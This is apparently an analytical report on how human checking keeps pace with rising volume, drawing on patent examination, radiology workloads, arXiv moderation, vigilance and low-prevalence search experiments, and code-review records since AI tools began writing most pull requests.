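Before the 2012 survey, Tenopir and King suggested that the time available for reading "may be reaching a maximum capacity". After it, Tenopir and colleagues suggested that half an hour might be about the shortest time for a productive reading. If both were true, an academic could get through at most about 290 readings a year. Academics would have handled the first decades of growth in the literature mainly by reading faster, but would have to leave any further growth unread. The evidence for either limit is weak, though. One survey without an increase cannot show that reading time has stopped rising, and someone looking at the 1977 figures might have thought 120 hours was the maximum.

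### Email

Email is easier to ignore than most work, so it shows what people do when they don't have to deal with every item. In *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015) studied 2 million Yahoo Mail users and 16 billion messages over several months. They compared days when people received different numbers of messages.

People sent more replies on busier days, but replies grew more slowly than incoming messages. People answered about 25% of messages when few arrived, and less than 5% when around 100 arrived in a day. Much email needs no answer, so Kooti and colleagues repeated the analysis with only messages from people the user had written to. The share answered still fell as the number of messages rose.

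Suppose a person receives ten messages on a light day and answers a quarter of them, sending two or three replies. On a day with 100 messages, the same person sends fewer than five. Messages have increased tenfold and replies have at most doubled, which gives an elasticity of 0.3 or less. If a light day meant five messages instead, the upper limit would be about 0.46. Replies also got shorter on busy days, so the time spent writing them probably rose even less than their number. Total time on email could still have risen faster, because people also read messages they never answer.

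Teenagers and older users both coped by giving the average message less attention, but in different ways. Teenagers kept answering about the same share of their messages but wrote shorter replies. Older users answered a smaller share, and their replies changed much less.

People who sent a lot of email also kept up better than those who sent little, perhaps because practice helps or because their jobs or habits make them answer more. The study did not follow people over years of rising email, so some of the difference between busy and quiet days may be a difference between people who receive a lot of email and those who receive little.

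People also replied to email sooner on busy days, whereas reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study took longer over time to respond to AI-written pull requests. Both results can be true, because an unanswered email has no reply time and so isn't counted in the average. If people answer the newest messages and forget the rest, the average delay can fall while unanswered mail accumulates. Pull requests usually need a decision before they can merge, so their long waits stay in the average.

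### Skimming and ignoring in review

The total time academics spent reading increased in the surveys, so it was not strictly fixed. Email users also did more on busier days. But in both cases, effort grew far less than volume.

With an elasticity of 0.3, the ten-person team that began with 100 pull requests and 40 hours of review a week would review for about 56 hours a week if its output tripled. It could spend 11 minutes on each of the 300 pull requests instead of 24, or spend the full 24 minutes on 139 of them and leave the other 161 unreviewed.

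Whether it is better to skim every change or ignore some depends on the mistakes the team is looking for. Skimming may be enough to notice that a change touches the wrong file, but a subtle error might take 20 minutes of careful reading to find, and a reviewer who spends 11 minutes on every change could then miss nearly all such errors. Ignoring some changes leaves them unchecked, so it works better when reviewers can tell which changes matter. Scientists can partly judge which papers matter from titles, abstracts and colleagues' recommendations. This may be harder for reviewers of AI-written code if the descriptions of risky and harmless changes look alike.

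If a person must approve every change, reviewers can't openly ignore any of them, which pushes them towards skimming or approving some changes unread.

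## Patent examiners, radiologists and peer reviewers under rising caseloads

When more work arrives than people have time to check, an institution can hire more checkers, spend less time on each item, let the queue grow, or restrict what comes in. Patent offices, hospitals and scientific publishers have between them tried all four, and some have recorded how the checking changed.

### Patent examiners who get fewer hours

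A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new enough and far enough from obvious to deserve a patent. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) reports that the US Patent and Trademark Office receives 300,000 to 500,000 applications a year. An applicant may wait several years for a final decision, but the examiner spends only 19 hours on the application on average. Much of that time goes into searching for "prior art", the earlier patents and publications that might show the invention isn't new.

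The patent office sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on an application. It allows more time for complicated technologies and cuts the allowance by 10% to 15% with each promotion, presumably because it expects experienced examiners to work faster. An examiner at grade GS-14 on the federal pay scale gets about half as much time as one at GS-7 for the same application.

Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions to study what happens when a checker gets less time. They collected 1.4 million applications that about 9,000 examiners had decided by July 2012, and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. This rules out the explanation that lenient examiners get promoted more often. Supervisors assign applications within a technology group more or less at random, so promoted examiners should not have received better inventions. Because examiners reach each grade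 after different numbers of years, Frakes and Wasserman could also at least partly separate the effect of promotion from that of experience.

The hours in this table are for applications about artificial intelligence, and the grant rates cover all technologies:

| Pay grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
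| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner.

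The law helps explain why less time leads to more approvals. An application is presumed valid, so an examiner must grant the patent unless they can give a reason to reject it. Finding a reason takes time, especially when the reason is that the invention is obvious, because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents. Obviousness made up a smaller share of rejections after promotions. Examiners also seem to have searched less. On average, examiners found 55% of the prior art listed in a granted patent, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share was four percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. This measure covers only granted patents, so the difference may partly reflect which applications were granted.

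The rising grant rate could mean that examiners made more mistakes after promotion, or that junior examiners might have been rejecting good inventions. Owners were less likely to pay to renew the patents that examiners granted after promotion, which suggests that the additional patents were worth less.

Lighter supervision is another possible reason grant rates rose after promotion. Examiners can sign some decisions alone from the second stage of GS-13, and all of them at GS-14. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no such formal change. They tended to fall the longer an examiner stayed in one grade. By examiners' ninth year at GS-14, their grant rate was about seven percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. Experience seems to have made them better at finding objections, but they had less time to do so after each promotion.

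The office's allowances fix the time per application and let the total vary with the number of applications, which is the opposite of a travel time budget. If applications doubled and the mix of grades stayed the same, the office would need twice the hours. But senior examiners get less time per application, so an examiner with 1,500 hours a year for AI applications would finish about 33 at GS-7 and 64 at GS-14. As staff move from GS-7 to GS-14, the office can handle nearly twice as many applications in the same total hours, without anyone deciding that each one deserves less scrutiny.

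### Radiologists with more images to read

Radiologists mostly check the output of machines, and faster machines can give them more to do. According to *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training*, newer, faster MRI scanners let hospitals scan more patients a day, but radiologists need as long as before to report on each one. The guidelines allow 1.5 hours of a radiologist's time for every hour the scanner room is in use.

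The number of images has grown much faster than the number of patients. In *The effects of changes in utilization*, McDonald and colleagues (2015) counted the CT and MRI scans at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, between 1999 and 2010. The table gives their totals for examinations and images and their rate per minute. The other rows are calculated from those figures.

| | 1999 | 2010 |
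|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 84,409 | 147,336 |
| Images | 9.3 million | 94.3 million |
| Images per examination | 110 | 640 |
| Images per radiologist, per minute of the workday | 2.9 | 16.1 |
| Seconds per image | 21 | 3.7 |
| Radiologist workday minutes per examination | 38 | 40 |

People often cite the fall to under four seconds per image as a sign of how overloaded radiologists have become. But the same figures imply that the clinic's total radiologist time grew about 1.8 times, slightly more than the number of examinations. With examinations as the unit of output, the review elasticity was about 1.1. With images, it was about 0.26. (These minutes include everything radiologists do in a working day, so the time they spent reading was shorter.)

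Neither the number of exams nor the number of images is an exact measure of a radiologist's workload. Many of the extra images are thinner slices through the same organs, and a radiologist can scroll through a stack without studying each one separately. Still, 640 images show more detail than 110, so there is more to miss. Measuring code review by pull requests or by lines of code raises the same problem.

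Newer figures show that American practices handled the growth mostly by hiring more radiologists. *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden*, a report in the trade publication Radiology Business, summarises a study of 46 million examinations at about 170 practice sites. Between 2018 and early 2024, examinations rose by about 31% and the number of radiologists by nearly 24%. The average radiologist read 49.1 examinations a day at the start and 49.4 at the end.

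These numbers are not fully consistent. If examinations per day were flat, the total days worked should have risen by about 30%. But days per radiologist fell by almost 5%, so even with the hiring, total days rose by only 18%. The mismatch may arise because the averages count a part-time radiologist as much as a busy full-time one. If the length of a working day did not change, the elasticity was between 0.6 and 1.

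Individual radiologists also differed widely from the average. The busiest quarter went from 56.6 examinations a day to 73.9, and worked 20% more days. Unless they also worked longer days, they spent 23% less time on each examination. The least busy quarter had started with a heavier load, but went from nearly 79 examinations a day to 54, so the two groups partly swapped workloads.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* got responses from every radiology department in the UK. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of complex scans grew by 5.9% a year, or 33% in total, while the number of full-time-equivalent consultant radiologists grew by 3.9% a year, or 21% in total. If consultants spent the same share of their time reading scans throughout, the elasticity of reading time with respect to the number of complex scans was about 0.67.

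Consultant radiologists spend just under half their time reporting on scans. Preparing for and attending meetings with other specialists took about four hours a week in 2015 and 6.4 hours in 2025, so some of the time gained by hiring more of them probably went to meetings.

Hospitals also bought extra reading time. In 2025, the UK's National Health Service spent £362 million on private reading companies, extra paid sessions and temporary doctors, more than twice as much as in 2021. The College calculates that this could have paid for over 3,000 consultants, while the service is short of about 2,300. That year, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze. Bought-in reading raises total review time, but it can also create more checking. One clinical director complained about the time the department's own radiologists spent rereading outsourced scans.

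Scans have also become harder to read. Complex scans rose from 22% of the UK total in 2019 to 28% now. *Workload and diagnostic yield of acute neuroradiology scans during on-call hours* found that the on-call workload at one European hospital rose by 130% between 2009 and 2023, because doctors ordered more CT scans and the scans were more complex.

### AI reading aids and longer waits

Three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI. More than half use it to help interpret images, but nearly three-quarters of those say it has had no effect on their workload. The Royal College of Radiologists thinks tools for paperwork, such as drafting reports, could help more, but few departments have them.

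AI can change how radiologists divide their time, even if the total stays the same. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a system in German breast screening that marks some examinations as probably normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on those and 67 on the rest. The researchers could not time radiologists who worked without the system, so it is unclear whether it saved time. The marked examinations may have been easier, or radiologists may have spent the time they saved on them looking longer at the others. The controlled experiments in the next section are a better test of whether such aids speed people up.

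Meanwhile, patients are waiting longer for their outpatient scans to be interpreted. Researchers at the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, an American research group, measured this wait using insurance claims from Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. It rose by 27% in 2024 and by 177% between 2014 and 2024, with nearly all of the increase in the last three years, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). In the institute's earlier analysis, which ended in 2023, the wait for interpretation had more than quadrupled for CT scans and risen by 63% for X-rays, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

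The percentages are large partly because the wait used to be very short. HealthDay's *2014 to 2023 saw increase in imaging turnaround time* (2026) gives an average turnaround of 0.109 days for that decade, so most patients presumably still got a same-day reading. England has a more serious backlog. AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* cites official data that nearly a million scan results took more than a month in 2025, despite the record spending on outside readers.

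The waits may have grown partly because radiologists refused to read faster as scans piled up. The institute's researchers suggested that imaging may have reached a "tipping point" at which the workforce could absorb no more growth. If so, the elasticity radiology had while it was hiring fast enough may not last.

### Limits on what people can submit

Unlike radiologists, most people who check scientific papers are unpaid. On the website arXiv, researchers post papers, usually before a journal's reviewers have examined them. Volunteer moderators decide whether each submission meets basic scholarly standards, which takes much less work than a full peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own figures: 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions therefore about doubled in eight years,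 then did so again in two. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

arXiv had already tried several ways to reduce the load. In late 2025, it began to require outside peer review for computer science review articles and position papers, as The Decoder reported. Gault (2026), writing for 404 Media, lists two more: in January 2026 arXiv started asking new authors for an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI "slop". The first two measures save moderators time by giving some of the checking to others, so they need not reduce the total.

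On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with at most three under consideration at once. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its tools and procedures. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time with low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

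Submissions rose despite the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September. October is a day longer, though, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. Submissions had been growing by nearly 3% a month on average, so the limit may have slowed them a little, but one month of data is too little to tell.

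The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that large collaborations can get around the limit by taking turns submitting, because it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors. A limit on the number of papers may also encourage authors to put more into each one. That could be an improvement where people have been splitting one study into several thin papers, but moderators would have longer papers to check.

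Before AI, the effort of writing a paper limited how many anyone could submit. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has replaced this limit with one based on how much time its volunteers have, so that people's time now determines how much science gets recorded. This fairly describes any institution that insists on human checking and cannot add checkers, although researchers can still post their papers elsewhere.

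Journals and conferences face a harder version of this problem because a full review takes much longer than moderation. They recruit reviewers mainly from people who write papers. Suppose 1,000 researchers each submit one paper a year, and each paper needs three five-hour reviews. Each researcher must then spend 15 hours a year reviewing. If the field grows to 2,000 researchers, papers and reviewers both double, so each researcher still spends 15 hours. If the original 1,000 instead use AI to write two papers each, each must spend 30 hours a year reviewing.

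The recent growth seems closer to the second case. Boboris describes a sharp rise in submissions per author across open-access repositories, so the number of papers is growing faster than the number of people who could review them. Software teams are in the same position when AI lets each developer write more code.

### Who pays for more checking

The ten-person team from earlier, with 40 hours of review a week, would have the same four choices if its output tripled to 300 pull requests:

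- With 20 more reviewers, it would have 120 hours and could keep spending 24 minutes on each change.
- With no new reviewers, it could cut the time to eight minutes.
- If it kept to 24 minutes, 200 changes a week would join a queue. After ten weeks, a new change would have 2,000 ahead of it and would wait 20 weeks.
- It could let each developer submit only ten changes a week, and give up the additional output.

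Letting changes queue works in the long run only if output falls again or people withdraw their changes. Otherwise, the team eventually has to choose one of the other three options, and only hiring adds review time.

Radiology is the clearest case of total review time growing, and its funding tracks workload more closely than arXiv's does. Medicare pays American radiologists for each service, so a practice that reads more scans earns more and can afford more radiologists. But paying per scan doesn't guarantee that radiologists will keep spending the same time on each one. The American College of Radiology reports that Medicare raised its basic payment rate for 2026 by about 3%, but also applied a 2.5% "efficiency adjustment" that reduces payment for many services. If the payer expects doctors to work faster, a practice must speed up or earn less for its time.

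UK radiologists work mostly for a tax-funded service, yet the number of consultants rose by 21% in five years, close to the 24% rise in six years at the American practices. So more checking can be funded without fees per item. Such fees may still make it easier to hire staff for the extra work, since British hospitals froze recruitment to save money and then paid outside companies to read the scans.

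How the Patent Office is funded can also influence whether it grants patents. Wasserman told a US Senate committee that the office's examination fees cover less than half the cost of examination. The office makes up the difference with fees it collects only if it grants a patent, which gives it a reason to grant more when money is short. In a 2017 proposal for the Hamilton Project, a policy group, Frakes and Wasserman recommended changing the fees, limiting repeat applications for the same invention and giving examiners more time.

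A pull request brings in no fee. A company that saves money by having AI write its code could spend some of the savings on reviewers, but nothing requires it to. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of reviewers fell far behind the number of pull requests, while radiology hiring came much closer to keeping up with examinations.

Radiology also had more time to adjust, because volumes grew by only 5% or 6% a year, but it still ran short of radiologists. A British radiologist spends almost six years in specialty training. In the United States, training posts increased by 33% between 2010 and 2025, but AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the number of practising radiologists grew by only 12%. A company whose output triples in little more than a year would have to find reviewers who are already qualified, and its competitors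 would probably be looking for them too.

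## Experiments on checking faster, longer and for rarer errors

Patent examiners approved more applications when they had fewer hours for each one, but their experience and supervision changed at the same time. Experiments can change one condition at a time and count the errors people miss, which gives a better idea of the harm from scrutinizing each item less.

### Reading at double speed

In one experiment, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their usual speed, which the researchers had measured beforehand, and another 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. At normal speed they made 6 major misses in 60 scans (10%), and at double speed they made 16 (27%). Four of the five did worse when they hurried. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, but with five readers its true size is uncertain.

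In the time it takes to read 100 scans normally, a radiologist could read 200 at double speed. At these rates, the radiologist would make about 53 major misses instead of 10. But reading only the first 100 would miss everything in the other 100, so if nobody else is available to read those, hurrying may still find more disease.

Hospital records can give a different impression. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital, in which speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors. The two results are compatible because radiologists who set their own pace can read easy scans quickly and slow down for hard ones, so their fastest reports need not be their least accurate. The experiment made radiologists read faster even when a scan was hard, as a growing queue might.

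### When errors are rare

As AI systems improve, the people checking them find fewer mistakes, and people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

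Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. With these added, about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

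The rarity of each kind of error also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees missing tests in AI-written code might similarly keep catching them but overlook a rare security flaw.

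However, a checker who misses a larger share of errors may still miss fewer of them if errors are rarer. Suppose Wolfe's percentages applied to 1,000 AI answers. The checker would miss 35 errors if half the answers were wrong, but only three if 1% were. Output would have to grow about twelvefold before the checker missed 35 errors again. Checking would also seem much less worthwhile. At 24 minutes per answer, checking 1,000 answers takes 400 hours. That is less than an hour for each error found if half the answers are wrong, but 57 hours if 1% are. A manager who saw those figures might well cut the time for checking.

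Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some misses are hasty responses. In one laboratory study, people caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls and were regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between rare and common targets.

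Giving people more time may not help them find rare errors. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on the answers, improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. A software team could try something similar by planting known errors among AI-written changes, but reviewers would then spend some of their time on the planted errors.

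Adding people can fail too if most of them make the same mistake, because a majority vote will usually repeat it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems. In one experiment where 10% of items were positive, individuals missed more than half of the positives, and combining several people's answers did not help.

### Long sessions

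Checking can also get worse over the course of a session. In 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch for brief, occasional signals and found that they did clearly worse after the first half hour. A half-hour break, an interruption such as a phone call, or feedback on performance could reduce or prevent the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* puts the usual decline within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

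After 75 years of research, psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. People may become worse at telling signals from everything else, become less willing to report a signal they are unsure of, or stop looking.

Vigilance tasks use fleeting signals, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A pull request also stays on the screen, so a code reviewer whose attention drifts can reread it, unlike a participant in these experiments.

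Long hours still seem to matter in medical practice, although the effect looks modest. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 8,062 images that ten trainee radiologists interpreted while working long hours. Major discrepancies between their first reading and the final one occurred in 2% of reports from the last two hours of a shift, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. Time of day or the type of case could explain some of the difference.

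The median developer in Newman and colleagues' survey reviewed for six to ten hours a week, which can easily be split into short sessions between other tasks. Someone who reviewed for 30 hours would have less other work to break up the reviewing. If review time rises in proportion to output, reviewers may find fewer errors in the later hours than in the earlier ones.

### Trusting a machine's suggestion

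Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

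| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated, so the experiment measures how radiologists react to advice presented as AI output rather than how well they work with a real product.

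A more favourable result comes from *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot study in which radiologists edited draft reports from GPT-4. The researchers put one to three errors into half of the drafts. The drafts cut average reporting time by 24%, from 573 seconds to 435, with no statistically significant difference in clinically important errors. But a pilot study could easily miss a real difference, and errors in half the drafts may have kept the radiologists more alert than they would be with an AI system that made fewer errors.

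People can also trust a machine too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on diagnostic tools and concludes that people rely more on better automation, but still less than its accuracy justifies. When they rely on it too little, they spend some of their checking time redoing work that was already right.

### Checking what language models produce

Finding a mistake in code or an argument usually takes more reasoning than spotting a shape in an image. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a "silent defect" that passed the automatic checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass these checks and still be wrong. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

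Almost everyone did some checking, but much of it could not have revealed the problem:

| How far participants got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required automatic check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without this kind of targeted testing. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's balance but ignored them. Rerunning the example from the instructions might not reveal this. A participant had to read the relevant code or think to test a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

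Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They chose how long to spend, and those who found a defect then needed time to fix it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen their earlier results. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the later tasks, but their checks were better aimed. When participants missed a defect, they were still confident in their solution 79% of the time.

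Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning questions. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the answers and left the reasoning before it intact. Depending on the answers' length, participants accurately judged 71% to 81% of correct answers but only 25% to 54% of wrong ones. They did best on wrong answers of medium length, though this advantage is uncertain because the estimates for different lengths overlap. On short and long wrong answers, they did worse than chance.

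Better presentation can save time without making the checking much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a small study, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company judge answers that an AI agent had found on the web. One interface showed a long record of the agent's steps. The other added a summary of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the summary and 271 without it. Overall, participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the summary and 35 of 48 without it. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the summary, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

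AI critiques, which point out possible flaws, have had mixed results. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites earlier work in which critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. But in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers did 72 reviews of code with planted problems, and even an excellent automated review did not save them time. They also accepted as valid most of the issues that ChatGPT raised. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) likewise found no significant change in how long people took to inspect software requirements when they used ChatGPT, and it reported a negative effect on the inspection.

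Help from AI seems least useful when the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing them the model's two leading answers helped on the 46 questions the model had got right but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Showing people arguments for both sides did help with wrong answers.

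In most of these experiments, a third to two-thirds of the items contained errors. When AI output is usually correct, reviewers may miss a larger share of the errors, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. But developers at work often know their code better than participants in experiments do, and have more reason to care about it. One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked less because the tasks felt low-stakes.

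### What each extra minute finds

What a cut in checking time costs depends on how detection rises with time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, takes a simple curve from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things. If an item contains an error, the chance of finding it within t minutes is:

D(t) = 1 − exp(−t/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find the error. Until the error is found, each minute of checking has the same chance of finding it. Early minutes therefore add the most to the overall chance of finding the error, because it is more likely to have been found already by the later ones.

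Under this curve, when the checking time is halved, the share of errors missed rises to its square root. If every CT scan in the speed experiment had contained exactly one major finding, the predicted miss rate would have risen from 10% to 32%. The actual figure was 27%. This is only a rough check, since scans can contain several findings or none.

Other tasks may require a minimum time before checking can find anything. A reviewer might need ten minutes just to understand what a change is meant to do. Suppose the ten-person team still has 40 hours for review, its output has tripled to 300 pull requests a week, and 30 of them contain an error. It could spend eight minutes on each, or 24 minutes on a random 100:

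| How long errors take to find | Errors found, 8 minutes on all 300 | Errors found, 24 minutes on 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes on average | 24 | 10 |
| 20 minutes on average | 10 | 7 |
| 10 minutes to understand the change, then 5 on average | 0 | 9 |

In the first two rows, skimming everything finds more errors. In the last row it finds none, because no review lasts long enough. Even in the first row, the team now misses six errors a week, when it would have missed almost none before its output tripled.

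For images, the evidence suggests that detection improves steeply in the first moments of viewing. *Temporal Characteristics of Radiologists' and Novices' Lesion Detection in Viewing Medical Images* found that radiologists, and even novices, detected lesions well when each image appeared for half a second. The Mayo Clinic's 3.7 seconds per image may therefore be less alarming than it sounds, although radiologists also have to interpret what they see. Looking longer should help more with clearly visible targets than with faint ones. According to *Errors in visual search*, people miss clearly visible targets more or less at random but tend to miss the same faint ones repeatedly.

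A minimum checking time seems plausible for code, because the defects in *Looks Fine to Me* often required people to work out what could go wrong before they could test for it. But none of the experiments on language-model output described here assigned people different amounts of time, so they cannot show what that minimum is. They do suggest that detection can level off well below 100%. With the older interface in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, people spent 252 seconds on wrong answers they accepted, almost as long as the 271 seconds they spent on those they rejected. Extra time may find very little if someone is checking the wrong thing.

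Less scrutiny per item can also be the right response to better AI. Let q be the share of items with an error, R the minutes needed to fix an error that a checker finds, and c the minutes it costs if nobody finds it. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute later. With the curve above, the best checking time is:

t\* = κ × ln(q(c − R)/κ)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600. If 10% of items contain an error, each deserves about 12 minutes. At 1%, each deserves less than one minute, and below about 0.85% none. In both of the cases where checking pays, about 0.85% of items still end up with an undetected error, so the better AI system saves time without making the final work more accurate.

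If output grew tenfold while the AI's error rate fell from 10% to 1%, total review time should therefore fall by about a third. But the number of undetected errors would grow tenfold, because there would be ten times as many items.

This calculation assumes that the checker knows the error rate. Lijo tested what happens when the checker has the wrong rate, using an AI reviewer that compared AI-written briefs with company filings. When the reviewer was told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The experiment doesn't measure how people would react, but they can also underestimate the error rate when an AI system's reputation is better than its work on the task at hand.

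## Records of code review since AI began writing the code

Software teams kept records of who reviewed which code long before AI tools began writing it. These records show how working reviewers responded as output grew, so they are the most direct evidence on whether checking increases with output.

The main studies all use records from GitHub, a service where developers store code and work on it together. Each pull request shows the lines it would add or remove, and automatic tests usually run before colleagues look at it. Reviewers can comment on particular lines or on the whole change.

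Code review catches mistakes and teaches people about code they did not write. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe review as an implicit social contract in which contributors make their changes easy to review and reviewers give them scarce attention in return. AI tools strain this arrangement because they reduce the work of producing a change but not necessarily the work of reviewing it.

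### A company that tripled its output

He et al. tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The share of pull requests it labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

The table takes 100 pull requests from early 2025 and scales them up to April 2026, using the growth in volume and the share of pull requests that got each kind of review:

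| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times | – |
| A person reviewed | 89 | 211 | 2.4 times | 0.76 |
| A person reviewed, with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times | 0.45 |
| A person approved silently | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times | 0.95 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 | 9 times | 1.9 |
| An AI tool reviewed | 19 | 260 | 14 times | 2.3 |

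The elasticities use the same formula that earlier gave 0.36 for the number of reviewers, which grew only 1.5-fold. People looked at more than twice as many changes as before, but most of the additional reviews were silent approvals. The number of changes that nobody looked at grew ninefold.

These elasticities are approximate, partly because the growth in volume is measured from January to April 2025, while the review shares may start from slightly different months. The share of merged pull requests with a written comment had peaked at about 48% before the company set its goal of doubling output. If measured from that peak, the elasticity for commented reviews would be 0.27 instead of 0.45.

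None of the figures measures review time in minutes, but they do narrow the range of how much it could have grown. If a review with a comment took 20 minutes and a silent approval took two, both before and after the increase, total review time would have grown 1.8 times, an elasticity of 0.52. The elasticity would be 0.76 if silent approvals took as long as other reviews, and 0.45 if they took no time.

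The time per review may also have changed. The median pull request nearly doubled in length. If reviewers spent 31% longer on each change they looked at, total review time would have grown as fast as the number of pull requests, though not as fast as the number of lines. But people commented on only 31% of the changes they reviewed in April 2026, down from 44% earlier, which makes it less likely that they were reading each one more closely. AI reviewers may, however, have dealt with some of the faults that people used to point out.

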